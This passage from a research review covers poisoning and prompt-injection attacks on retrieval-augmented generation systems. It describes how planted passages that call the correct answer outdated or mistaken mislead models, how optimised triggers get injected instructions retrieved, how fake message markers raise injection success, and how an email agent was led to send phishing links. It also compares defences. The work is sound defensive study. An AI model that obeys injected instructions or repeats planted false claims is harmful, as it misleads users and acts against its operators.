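Qwen shows the familiar U shape: the attack works better with the misleading document at either end of the prompt than at a random position. The random positions include some first and last ones, so the true gap between the ends and the middle is somewhat larger. With Mistral, only the last position helps the attacker, and with Llama, position hardly matters.

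The position effects are much larger in Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), *ReliabilityRAG*, another paper about a defence. The researchers replaced one of ten search results with a false passage and measured accuracy, so a lower figure means a more harmful attack. These are the results for undefended models on Natural Questions:

| Model | No attack | False passage ranked 1st | False passage ranked 10th |
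|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 56.2% | 56.4% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4% | 47.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% |

Placing a false passage first did not reduce Mistral's accuracy, but placing it tenth lowered accuracy by almost 15 points. On the TriviaQA question set, Mistral's accuracy was 46.0% with the false passage first and 17.6% with it last. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern on both sets.

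The false passage replaces whatever document held its rank, so this design changes both the false passage's position and the genuine evidence that remains. Putting it at rank 1 removes the best genuine passage, while putting it at rank 10 removes one that probably mattered little. GPT-4o-mini's larger loss at rank 1 may therefore reflect the missing evidence more than the position. The results for Mistral and Llama are more convincing because both did worse when the false passage came last, even though they had lost a less useful document.

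The fourth study, *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), found that position had almost no effect. It tested a planted passage that names the correct answer and explains it away, placing it in each of five positions among four genuine passages. The test used 100 Natural Questions items that the system answered correctly without an attack. Across the five positions, the attack succeeded on 93% to 95% of the questions with Mistral 7B and 89% to 93% with Llama 3.1 8B, with no trend from first to last.

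The order of sentences inside the passage mattered much more. Moving the denial of the correct answer to the last sentence lowered average attack success across four models by 9 to 14 points, depending on the question set. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that an early denial settles the conflict before the model can recover the correct answer.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how strong the planted text is. Suppose that the log-odds of success are the sum of the text's strength s and the advantage of its position b:

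ln( p / (1 − p) ) = s + b

If a better position adds 0.4 to b, an attack's success rate would rise from 50% to 60%, but from 93% to only about 95%. The same positional advantage would therefore be easy to see with the PoisonedRAG texts and nearly invisible with DenialRAG.

It would also be indistinguishable from noise, because with 100 questions, a difference of two points is two questions. In a separate test with five passages, Zhurekbay and colleagues recorded 89% for Mistral with the same planted passages, which is lower than every figure in their position test. Their result shows that a strong attack doesn't need a good position, but it doesn't show that position has no effect on Mistral.

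The wording of an injected instruction, as well as its strength, can change how much position matters. Shen and colleagues gave Mistral 50 search results, one containing an injected instruction. When the instruction demanded the wrong answer, accuracy was 38.8% with that result first and 9.2% with it last. When it asked for both the correct and the wrong answer, joined by "or", accuracy was 39.0% with the result first and 33.4% with it last. The two instructions were about equally effective when placed first, but moving to the end strengthened the second far less.

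The number of competing passages seems to matter too. When Shen and colleagues used lists of 50 results in their Natural Questions tests with false claims, the accuracy gap between placing the attack first and placing it last grew from 5 points to about 10 for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 15 to 18 for Mistral. DenialRAG's position test used only five passages, so it would probably have missed an effect that appears in longer lists.

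The most influential position also differs between models, and between tasks for the same model. GPT-4o-mini lost more accuracy on questions when the planted passage came first. But when it wrote biographies from ten search results, an injected instruction in first place reduced its quality score from 81 to 65.6, while one in last place reduced it to 9.8. An attacker therefore needs to know the model, the task and the prompt layout to work out which position to aim for.

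These experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters or older commercial models, so none of them measured how document position affects an attack on a current frontier model.

### Reordering as a defence

An operator could try to weaken planted passages by moving top-ranked results away from the positions the model favours, but the operator doesn't know which passage is false. Moving the first result to the middle of the prompt reduces its influence whether it is a planted passage or the best genuine one.

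A fixed order can also help an attacker. Reversing the list puts the top-ranked passage next to the question, the best position for attacking Mistral, so an attacker whose passage ranks first benefits. Keeping rank order puts the lowest-ranked passage in the prompt there instead. This may be worse, since an attacker who can't get a passage to the top of the ranking may still get one into the prompt at the bottom.

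Shuffling avoids both problems, and it did not measurably reduce accuracy in Cuconasu and colleagues' tests. It should come after packing, because shuffling earlier would change which passages fit the token budget. The benefit is likely to be small, though. In Dekel and colleagues' results, the attack succeeded about 55% of the time with the planted passage at the end and 50% with it in a random position, averaged over all three models. Training a model to use every position equally well would have a similar limit, since it would remove the advantage of a good position without making the false claim less believable.

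Reordering helps more when it uses evidence of which passages are suspect. GRADA lowers the rank of passages that closely resemble the question but have little in common with the other results. On MS MARCO, with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Zheng and colleagues used it to reorder five passages without removing any, and attack success fell by 17%. When they retrieved extra passages and kept only the top five after reranking, attack success fell further, from 21% to 10%. If an operator can identify a suspicious passage well enough to move it, removing it will usually work better.

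## When retrieved text competes with the system's instructions

The attacks described so far give the model false material without changing its task. Retrieved text can also compete with the operator's instructions, such as to answer only from the documents or to decline certain questions. Instruction overshadowing covers two ways this can happen. In indirect prompt injection, a retrieved passage contains instructions and the model obeys them. In dilution, the operator's instructions lose influence because a large amount of retrieved text surrounds them, even if that text contains no instructions. Researchers have demonstrated injection many times, but there is less evidence for dilution, and most of it comes from outside RAG.

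### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the operator's prompt, the retrieved passages and the user's question as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but the model processes the tokens on both sides of a marker in the same way, so a sentence inside a passage can work as a command. Whether it does depends on the model's training, which rewards following instructions.

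An attacker can also forge the boundaries between messages. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) planted instructions in the short texts that accompany 694 reading questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, a plain instruction to do something else succeeded 37% of the time, while one wrapped in fake markers to look like a new user message succeeded 97% of the time.

Phan and colleagues trace the idea to 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro described direct attacks, in which the user types an instruction to ignore the operator's instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues formalised the indirect version, in which the attacker hides the instruction in material the system later reads instead of typing it in. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) reports that Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations included remote control of an application and theft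 of data.

### Getting the instruction retrieved

Many early tests put the malicious text directly into the prompt or set up the search so that the system was certain to find it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether an ordinary search would find such text. They took 100 questions from each of 11 public search collections, which ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each question, they added a single document that told the model to answer "Yes" whatever the user asked.

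The document never appeared among the top five results, which is unsurprising, since a general command has little in common with a question about when a bridge opened. The planted instruction in the PoisonedRAG experiments did reach the prompt, but it contained the target question.

Chang and colleagues then put a short string of words, which they call a trigger, in front of the instruction solely to bring the document's vector closer to the question's. They found each trigger by querying the embedding model and reading the vectors it returned, which cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's model. On seven of the 11 collections, triggers of 5 to 10 tokens put the document in the top five almost every time. The two hardest collections needed triggers of about 15 tokens, which typically succeeded more than 80% of the time. On one of those two, repeating the question instead of using a trigger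 worked only about 20% of the time.

The size of the collection did not visibly affect whether the attack succeeded, but how closely the genuine documents matched the question did. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. An index with plenty of closely relevant material is therefore harder to attack in this way.

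The researchers also ran the complete attack on 11 open language models. It never succeeded without the trigger, but its success rate with the trigger was close to 100% for many combinations of model and collection. Larger models were no safer, and models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable than their base versions.

Retrieval is necessary for this attack but not always sufficient. In a second test, an AI agent based on GPT-4o searched a real archive of company emails, one of which was malicious. The search returned the malicious email every time, yet the agent gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 2% to 16% of cases. When the email instead contained an instruction to send a phishing link to all the user's contacts, the agent did so 92% to 99% of the time. It is unclear why the fixed answer rarely worked here after working so well in the RAG test. Possible reasons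 are that GPT-4o is a stronger model than the 11 open ones, that the agent read its search results through a tool, and that it could rewrite the question before searching.

Chang and colleagues tested only vector search, without keyword search or a reranker. This matters because a reranker stopped nearly all planted instructions in Yang and colleagues' experiments, although those had no optimised trigger. How well a trigger works also depends on the embedding model used to build it. Triggers built on a small Qwen model got the document retrieved only 10% of the time when the target used OpenAI's model, while those built on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested.

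### Stray instructions and larger models

Documents often contain instructions that nobody planted, such as an editor's note asking for a revision or a web form label naming an output format. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu et al., 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark that tests whether models can ignore such instructions. Each item has one task, such as translating a text or extracting information from it, and the text contains three stray instructions. A model passes only if it does the task, ignores all three and keeps the format intact.

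Within Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, the larger models did worse. Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Reasoning lowered the pass rate further for the conventional models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised it for the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

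Su and colleagues explain the decline with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. For the smallest model, the perplexity of distracted answers was 2.24 times that of correct ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ratio was only 1.30, so the two kinds of answer were almost equally predictable to it. But the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model, and the larger models in the family may be better at predicting its style, which could also explain the lower ratio.

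The finding does not establish that better models are generally easier to distract. Commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better than the open ones, though none was fully reliable. In Phan and colleagues' tests of deliberate attacks, which used short texts, the effect of model size depended on how the planted instruction was presented. A plain instruction succeeded 79% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 37% with the 70-billion one. An instruction disguised as a natural turn in the conversation succeeded 88% of the time with the smaller model and 98% with the larger one.

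### Does the operator's prompt fade?

Dilution can occur even when the retrieved text contains no instructions, because every added passage competes with the operator's prompt for attention. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, a 200-token prompt would receive 9% of it when followed by 2,000 tokens of passages, and 1.2% when followed by 16,000.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, turned this intuition into a theorem in October 2026. It compares two runs of a model that start with different prompts and continue with identical text. Any difference that remains inside the model must then come from the prompt. The theorem puts a ceiling on that difference:

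δ(t) ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

Here δ(t) is the size of the difference at the last layer after t tokens of shared text, P is the length of the longer prompt, L is the number of layers, and C is a constant that depends on the model. The logarithm appears because later tokens pick up some information from the prompt and pass it on. The logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the upper bound on δ(t) eventually falls towards zero.

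In plain words, the proof assumes that:

- every token can attend to all earlier text, using the standard form of attention;
- attention scores stay within fixed limits, so that no token can keep its share of attention however long the text becomes;
- the vectors that each layer rescales never come close to zero, since rescaling would then magnify tiny differences.

The limits on attention scores follow from the design of the models covered. Xiang checked the condition on the vectors for the texts in the study but did not prove it in general.

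The theorem's ceiling isn't useful for a real prompt. Trained models score some tokens so much higher than others that, with a 200-token prompt, the ceiling would become informative only after several billion tokens. The measurements are more relevant. In trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7) beyond the first layers, so each doubling of the text removed about a third of the remaining difference.

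Xiang also tested whether a small Qwen model would follow an instruction to answer only in French while writing 2,048 tokens. Only 31% of its answers stayed entirely in French, but increasing the model's attention to the instruction raised this to 94%. In the same kind of test with a larger version, the extra attention had the side effect of raising the share of answers that began discussing the instruction itself from 19% to at least 56%.

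Some of this carries over to RAG. In the main measurements, the text after the prompt was human-written and unrelated to it, which is quite close to an operator's prompt followed by retrieved passages. However, a smaller internal difference between two prompts doesn't mean the model stops following either of them. The decay measurements used models without instruction training and prompts of about 30 tokens, and in the French test the accumulating text was the model's own answer. Many RAG systems also put the question, and sometimes further instructions, after the passages, where very little text could dilute them.

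### Warnings in long prompts

The closest evidence from RAG is a by-product of Phan and colleagues' work on defences. They expanded their short texts to an average of 4,032 words and tested the same planted instructions in both versions. With one type of warning against obeying instructions in the data, average attack success rose from 43% in the short texts to 81% in the long ones, and with another it rose from 51% to 80%. Without any defence, the rate changed by about 5 points or less in each of the three models tested, so the longer texts mainly seem to have weakened the warnings.

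Repeating the user's request after the text held up better than the warnings did, with attack success 4 to 9 points lower in the long texts than in the short ones. This fits the dilution explanation, because the repeated request stays close to the point where the model begins its answer. But the experiment wasn't designed to test dilution, and the warnings differed from the repeated request in content as well as position.

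For safety filters, however, the volume of retrieved text does not seem to be the main cause. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) added retrieved documents to the input of models that judge whether a question or answer is harmful. One document was enough to change a significant number of judgments, and further documents changed few more. This finding and the earlier one may both be right, because judging whether text is harmful is a different task from following an operator's rules.

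An instruction's position can also mean the part of the prompt that contains it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked AI agents to check files one at a time instead of in a batch, and varied the wording and location of the request. It appeared in the system prompt (the part reserved for the operator), the user's message, a tool description, or several of these at once. Wording explained 35.8% of the variation in whether agents complied, and location explained 8.9%. However, the wordings ranged from a bare request to check the files to an explicit ban on batch reading, and such a wide range would make wording look important.

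The effect of location also differs between models. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules to follow at once. With 160 rules, putting them in the system prompt instead of the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. With 80 or more rules, no response from any model followed all of them, so having too many operator instructions can cause a model to miss some even without retrieved documents.

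Neither study tested whether models follow instructions less well as the amount of retrieved text grows. In a second experiment, Eliav varied the amount of supplied text from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, but measured only how accurately models recalled facts from it and whether they invented facts or accepted false ones. The two studies suggest that a short, explicit rule helps an operator more than a search for the ideal location, but they can't show whether models would still follow that rule when given 16,000 tokens of passages.

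### False facts and planted instructions

A planted instruction can do more damage than a false fact, especially in a system that can send email or run code, because it changes the task and not just the answer to the user's question. It is also easier to spot, because a command to the reader looks out of place in most reference material in a way that a false opening date for a bridge does not.

Rai measured this difference with a small detector that reads the question and the retrieved text together. The detector caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless texts on its own test set, but it caught almost none of the false facts from PoisonedRAG. It had learned to detect instructions that conflict with the user's purpose, and those passages contain none. The test set also consisted of artificial examples made in the same way as the training data, so the detector may do worse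 against real attackers.

An instruction to delete earlier output is normal in a software manual but suspicious in a news story. Rai tested 120 pairs of texts in which the same sentence was harmless in one and malicious in the other. The detector judged both texts correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 17.5% for a keyword filter. Prompt Guard, a public detector from Meta, caught 90% of attacks in the main test but also flagged 69% of harmless texts. Using it to filter a collection of manuals could remove much of the collection.

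False facts also get through relevance filters more easily than planted instructions, because a false fact has to match the question to be useful to the attacker. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reranker that stopped nearly all planted instructions did little against a plain false claim. An attacker who only wants the system to give a wrong date therefore has little reason to risk planting an instruction.

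### Separating instructions from data

The simplest defence is to mark where the retrieved text begins and ends, and to tell the model to treat everything inside as data. Phan and colleagues found that this reduced average attack success from 70% to 57% on short texts with Llama 3.1 70B. It had no effect on the attack with fake markers, which still succeeded 97% of the time. Repeating the user's request after the text brought the average down to 29%.

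Another approach is to train models to rank the sources of instructions, so that the operator outranks the user and retrieved text has no authority. Phan and colleagues object that this relies on the same instruction-following ability that attackers exploit. Training can still help. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 examples, rewarding it for doing the task and ignoring stray instructions. Its pass rate rose from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt, and from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and text were in the same message. Its general ability to follow instructions did not decline. But the same process generated the training and test examples, and none of them was a deliberate attack.

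A filter can also remove planted instructions before the model sees them. MINE, Phan and colleagues' own method, selects relevant text instead of looking for signs of an attack. It splits the retrieved text into pieces of a sentence or more, turns each into a vector, and searches for the set of pieces S that maximises

−½ log(1 − s²) − α · Var(S)

where s is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the chosen pieces, and Var(S) measures how widely the pieces are scattered around that average. The setting α, fixed at 0.4, controls how heavily scatter counts against a set. A planted instruction about something else lowers the similarity and increases the scatter, so the filter tends to drop it. Ranking the pieces by similarity alone was much less effective. With Llama 3.1 70B on short texts, it left attack success at 7.6%, compared with 0.6% for MINE.

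The next table shows results for the same model on the long texts. The adaptive attacker had complete knowledge of MINE and planted two pieces that matched the document's subject.

| Defence | Accuracy, five standard attacks | Attack success, five standard attacks | Accuracy, adaptive attack | Attack success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 75.5% | 2.9% | 98.9% |
| User's request repeated after the text | 69.9% | 25.5% | 58.5% | 39.8% |
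| Trained detector that removes instructions | 72.1% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| MINE | 89.3% | 0.4% | 65.1% | 23.2% |

The trained detector blocked every attack but often removed the answer too. Accuracy with this detector was only 4% on short texts with the conversational disguise. MINE did best overall and hardly affected normal use. Clean accuracy on short texts was 92.2% with it and 92.5% without it. Phan and colleagues describe MINE as the only usable defence against the adaptive attack, which seems too strong given how well repeating the request did. However, they designed that attack to defeat MINE, so the other defences had an easier test.

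The adaptive attack worked better because its instructions stayed on the subject, much as false facts do. MINE offers no obvious protection against false facts, since a passage that gives the wrong date for the bridge in question is both relevant and consistent with its neighbours. The benchmark also suits this kind of filter because one sentence in the long texts is enough to answer each question. The penalty on scatter might remove some of the evidence for a question that draws on several documents. Phan and colleagues add that the method for splitting text assumes ordinary prose and may work poorly on code or tables.

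Operators can remove some planted instructions even earlier, when they build the index. Khodayari and colleagues, cited by Rai, surveyed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages. Around 70% were in comments, headers and other parts of a page that browsers don't display. A system that indexes only visible text would never retrieve those, although attackers could respond by moving their instructions into the visible text.

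## Why correct evidence in the index or the prompt often fails to help

A system can give a wrong answer even when its index contains the correct one. The retriever may rank the correct passage too low to return it, or the passage may be retrieved but left out when the prompt is packed. Even if the passage reaches the prompt, the model may still repeat a rival claim.

In the bridge example, a single planted passage leaves both statements of the correct date, 1931, in the prompt. If the system then answers 1938, the model didn't use the correct date even though it was in the prompt. To study how a model handles conflicting claims, researchers have to choose the contents of the prompt themselves.

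### Relevant passages that don't answer the question

The most detailed study of this kind is *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind DistractionIF. One of their examples asks how many episodes the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has. The answer is 23. They used PoisonedRAG's black-box method to write five passages that give 24, and added them to the Natural Questions index.

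Contriever gave the highest-scoring planted passage a similarity score of 1.406. The highest-scoring genuine passage, a note about audience ratings, got 1.216. (These are presumably plain dot products, since cosine similarity can't exceed 1.) The top ten contained four planted passages and six genuine ones, and none of the genuine ones gave the number of episodes in season four. One mentioned 24 episodes for season one, which a careless reader could take as support for the false answer.

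The model in this case had no conflict to resolve because the prompt stated 24 four times for that season and never stated 23. Genuine text often doesn't contradict a false claim. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions items without an attack. For most questions, fewer than three of the five passages supported the correct answer.

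### How one passage changes the answer

Su and colleagues then left retrieval out and gave six models one passage at a time. They used three kinds of passage:

- an untouched passage, the genuine one that Contriever scored highest;
- an adversarial passage, written to give the wrong answer;
- a guiding passage, written in the same way as the adversarial one but with the correct answer.

The models chose between the correct answer, the wrong answer and "I don't know". The researchers scored them by F1, which here combines precision P (the share of attempted answers that were correct) with recall R (the share of all questions answered correctly):

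F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that always guessed between the two answers would score about 50. The table gives the scores on Natural Questions.

| Model | No passage | Untouched | Guiding | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.5 | 87.4 | 98.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4 | 94.4 | 72.5 | 98.0 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 90.4 | 98.0 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 77.3 | 96.0 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.3 | 83.9 | 98.0 | 51.0 |
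| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.4 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 59.4 |

With one adversarial passage, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B scored well below chance. The untouched passage also lowered every model's score. Claude gave no wrong answers with the untouched passage, but it answered only 55% of the questions. The prompt told models to choose "I don't know" if they couldn't find the answer, so part of this loss comes from following that instruction.

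The guiding passages raised every score, in most cases to 98. The models were clearly able to use a direct statement of the correct answer, but the top genuine passage often didn't contain one.

### Adding ordinary text and adding direct text

Su and colleagues kept one adversarial passage in the prompt and added more and more genuine ones, but the scores hardly improved. When they kept the total at ten passages and raised the number of adversarial ones from one to five, every model's score fell. They suggest that the number of misleading passages matters more than their share of the prompt, at least when the prompt holds only a few passages.

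This also helps explain the PoisonedRAG results, in which each additional planted text replaced a genuine one. If ordinary passages contribute so little, losing them probably did little harm, and the planted texts themselves caused most of the damage.

Guiding passages worked much better than untouched ones. Su and colleagues tried combinations of up to five guiding and five adversarial passages, and the guiding passages raised scores most when there were many adversarial ones. An operator can't write a guiding passage for every question that someone might attack, and would have to know the answer first. But for a few predictable questions, short entries that state the answer directly could be an easy precaution.

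Retrievers seem to rank correct, or "guiding", passages slightly higher than false ones. With five guiding passages in the Natural Questions index, Contriever ranked one of them first for 69% of the questions, compared with 59% when the five passages were adversarial. With DPR, another dense retriever, the figures were 75% and 54%. Su and colleagues suggest that correct passages may be closer to the retriever's training data. The advantage is too small to protect a system, since an adversarial passage still came first for about half the questions or more with nearly every retriever they tested.

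### Attacks that deal with the correct answer in advance

PoisonedRAG's texts assert the wrong answer and don't mention the right one. Several newer attacks need only one planted passage per question because that passage also explains why other sources disagree. They do this in different ways:

- CorruptRAG, the attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced, calls the correct answer outdated and claims that newer data support the wrong one. In one version, a language model rewrites this as ordinary prose.
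- DenialRAG calls the correct answer a mistake and gives a reason why earlier sources made it.
- The attack in *ToxicRAG*, by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), accepts that the correct answer used to be right, invents events that changed it, and names a series of authorities that supposedly agree.
- The attack in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), presents the correct answer as the established record and then reports an official correction. The attacker first asks the target system six questions to learn which sources it relies on.

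Bayes' rule shows why this might work. In the earlier calculation, passages A and B each favoured 1931 by 3 to 1. Suppose a planted passage claims that older guides all gave 1931 until someone found the original records. A reader who believes this expects to see 1931 in older guides whichever date is right. For that reader, A and B each have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they no longer count against 1938, and they may even seem to confirm the planted passage's story.

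This account fits a test by Zhang and colleagues of correct knowledge expansion, a defence that builds on retrieving more text and, as its name implies, adds text that supports the correct answer. On Natural Questions, the defence reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate with one planted text from 69% to 14% (the figure in the results table; the discussion gives 1%). The success rates of the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%.

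Ordinary passages did not dilute these attacks either. Zhurekbay and colleagues put one DenialRAG passage in the prompt and added up to 19 clean ones:

| Passages in the prompt | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Mistral 7B | 87% | 87% | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 90% | 88% | 86% | 83% |

The system had answered all of these questions correctly without an attack, but it may sometimes have relied on its training, so the clean passages may not always have contained the answer. The test is therefore strong evidence about dilution, but weaker evidence about what happens when a passage directly contradicts the false claim.

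Both DenialRAG and Logic Hijacking depend on mentioning the correct answer. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial from their passages, average success across four models and three question sets fell by 17 points. A single sentence of denial retained most of the effect. Zhao and colleagues varied two ingredients separately, using Llama 3.1 8B and 100 Natural Questions items:

| How the passage treats the correct answer | With an invented update | Without an update |
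|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges it | 82% | 65% |
| Denies it | 73% | 64% |
| Does not mention it | 60% | 55% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that conceding the correct answer works better than denying it, but the nine-point difference in their test could be chance (p = 0.078). The gap between acknowledging the answer and leaving it out is much clearer, at 22 points with the invented update. The six preliminary questions may not matter much. Skipping them lowered success by nine points on Natural Questions and five on HotpotQA and raised it by one on MS MARCO, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

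### Why the published rates differ

These papers tend to report their own attack as the strongest, but they also test some of the same older attacks, which allows a comparison. The table gives success rates for one planted passage with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Zhurekbay and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 56% | 34% | 30% |
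| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 66% | 65% | 77% |
| The paper's own attack | 88% | 82% | 88% |

In all three studies, CorruptRAG beat a plain false claim, by 10 to 47 points. The margins vary partly because the studies define success differently. Zhurekbay and colleagues count any response that contains the wrong answer, even if the response rejects it. Zhao and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the response endorses the wrong answer, and 98% of the 150 judgments checked by hand were accurate.

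The indexes differ even more. Lu and colleagues sampled between 115 and 127 genuine passages for their 100 Natural Questions items, a tiny fraction of the full collection. They put all 100 planted passages in the same small index, so searches also retrieved passages aimed at other questions. Planted text made up 47% of the average retrieved set, although planted text aimed at the question itself could fill at most one place in five. ToxicRAG succeeded 61% to 91% of the time across three question sets and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks were not all tested on the same questions.

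Logic Hijacking's results ranged from 24% to 82% across three question sets and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It averaged 60%, against CorruptRAG's 56%, but did worse than CorruptRAG on MS MARCO with three of the four models.

Similar tests of the same attack can produce very different success rates. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the rewritten CorruptRAG succeeded 85% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments and 44% of the time in Zhurekbay and colleagues'. Both groups used Contriever to retrieve five passages, one of them planted. The reason for the difference is unclear, so the ranking of attacks within one study deserves more weight than any single rate.

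### How well newer models resist

Zhurekbay and colleagues included models as recent as GPT-5.5. The next table averages their results over the three question sets.

| Model | Plain false claim (PoisonedRAG) | Correct answer called outdated (CorruptRAG) | Correct answer called a mistake (DenialRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% | 52% |
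| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 52% | 52% |

The larger commercial models resisted DenialRAG better than the two small models did, but GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against all three attacks. An instruction-style attack also produced the wrong answer in 94% of GPT-5.2's responses, compared with 45% of GPT-4o's.

GPT-5.5 resisted DenialRAG much better than CorruptRAG. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check DenialRAG's claim that an answer was always wrong against what it learned in training. It can't check CorruptRAG's claim that the facts have recently changed in the same way, because the change might have come after its training. This explanation fits the results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 but not for DeepSeek-V4-flash, which was about equally vulnerable to both attacks.

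The attack success rates for the newest models may be too high. If a model said that one document gives 1938 but explained why 1931 is more likely, this test would still count the answer as a success for the attacker. Stronger models probably write such answers more often. Zhao and colleagues used a stricter test but included no commercial models, so their results don't show how much this affects the rates.

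GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. Most evidence on planted passages that explain away the correct answer comes from open models with up to 70 billion parameters and commercial models from 2024, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often such passages would mislead the best current models.

### Sceptical prompts

Telling the model to question its documents is easy, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model. In Su and colleagues' single-passage test, a sceptical prompt raised GPT-4's score with an adversarial passage from 35.5 to 79.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 59.4 to 87.4. Llama 3 8B gained less than 7 points, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 49.0 to 37.0. The prompt did little harm when the passage was correct; GPT-4 scored 96 instead of 98.

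The sceptical prompt also added answer options for cases where the passage was wrong, which a real system wouldn't offer. Zhurekbay and colleagues ran a more realistic test in which models wrote their own answers. They used InstructRAG, a method that adds sceptical instructions to the prompt. The table again shows attack success averaged over three question sets.

| Model | CorruptRAG, usual prompt | CorruptRAG, sceptical prompt | DenialRAG, usual prompt | DenialRAG, sceptical prompt |
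|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 72% | 90% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 62% | 86% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 50% | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 29% | 74% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 24% | 69% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 14% | 52% | 23% |

The pattern from 2024 still holds. The two small models barely benefited, while attack success against GPT-5.2 fell by more than two thirds. GPT-5.2 could evidently reject many of these claims but did not do so under the usual prompt. Su and colleagues similarly think the older models tend to follow the supplied text unless the prompt allows them to disagree.

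Zhurekbay and colleagues did not report how sceptical instructions affected normal accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from models declining to answer. Their questions were also about public facts that a large model may have learned in training. Scepticism will probably help much less with questions the model can't answer from its training, such as one about a company's current refund policy.

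Prompting the models to be sceptical didn't make retrieval worthwhile under attack, either. When Su and colleagues combined such a prompt with the best of their five retrievers, GPT-4 scored 78.0 and Claude 89.5, but both would have done better with no documents.

### When the prompt demands trust

Many operators tell the model to rely on the supplied documents. Su and colleagues found that, with one adversarial passage, this instruction reduced GPT-4's score on Natural Questions to 5.0, compared with 35.5 under the neutral prompt.

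*In RAG We Trust?* studies an adversary who rewrites passages after retrieval by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation. Each prompt contained three passages and an instruction to answer only from them. The model was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The first row of the table covers questions that the model answered correctly from the original passages.

| Altered passages | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
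|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost | 0.4% | 35.7% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| Responses that repeat the false detail | 0% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |

The model's correct answers fell by much more than its false answers rose, because it often declined to answer. It declined in 31% of responses with no altered passages and in 63% with three. Declining did not mean the model had rejected the false detail, since it also declined to commit to an answer in 58% of the responses that repeated a false detail.

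When one passage was altered, it may have been the only one that contained the answer. The alteration would then have removed the correct evidence as well as contradicted it, so the loss doesn't show that the model ignored correct evidence in the other two passages. The sample also had only 37 distinct questions, and the plausible range for the 35.7% is 25% to 48%. These results replace an earlier version in which the supposed baseline already contained an altered passage.

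In the control tests, the model answered 83.7% of questions correctly from its training alone, compared with 77.6% from the original passages. When it was given three accurate passages on other subjects, it declined to answer every time, although it could answer most of the questions without them. When a model is strictly instructed to use only the documents, its training does not protect it against a false passage.

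### Health questions

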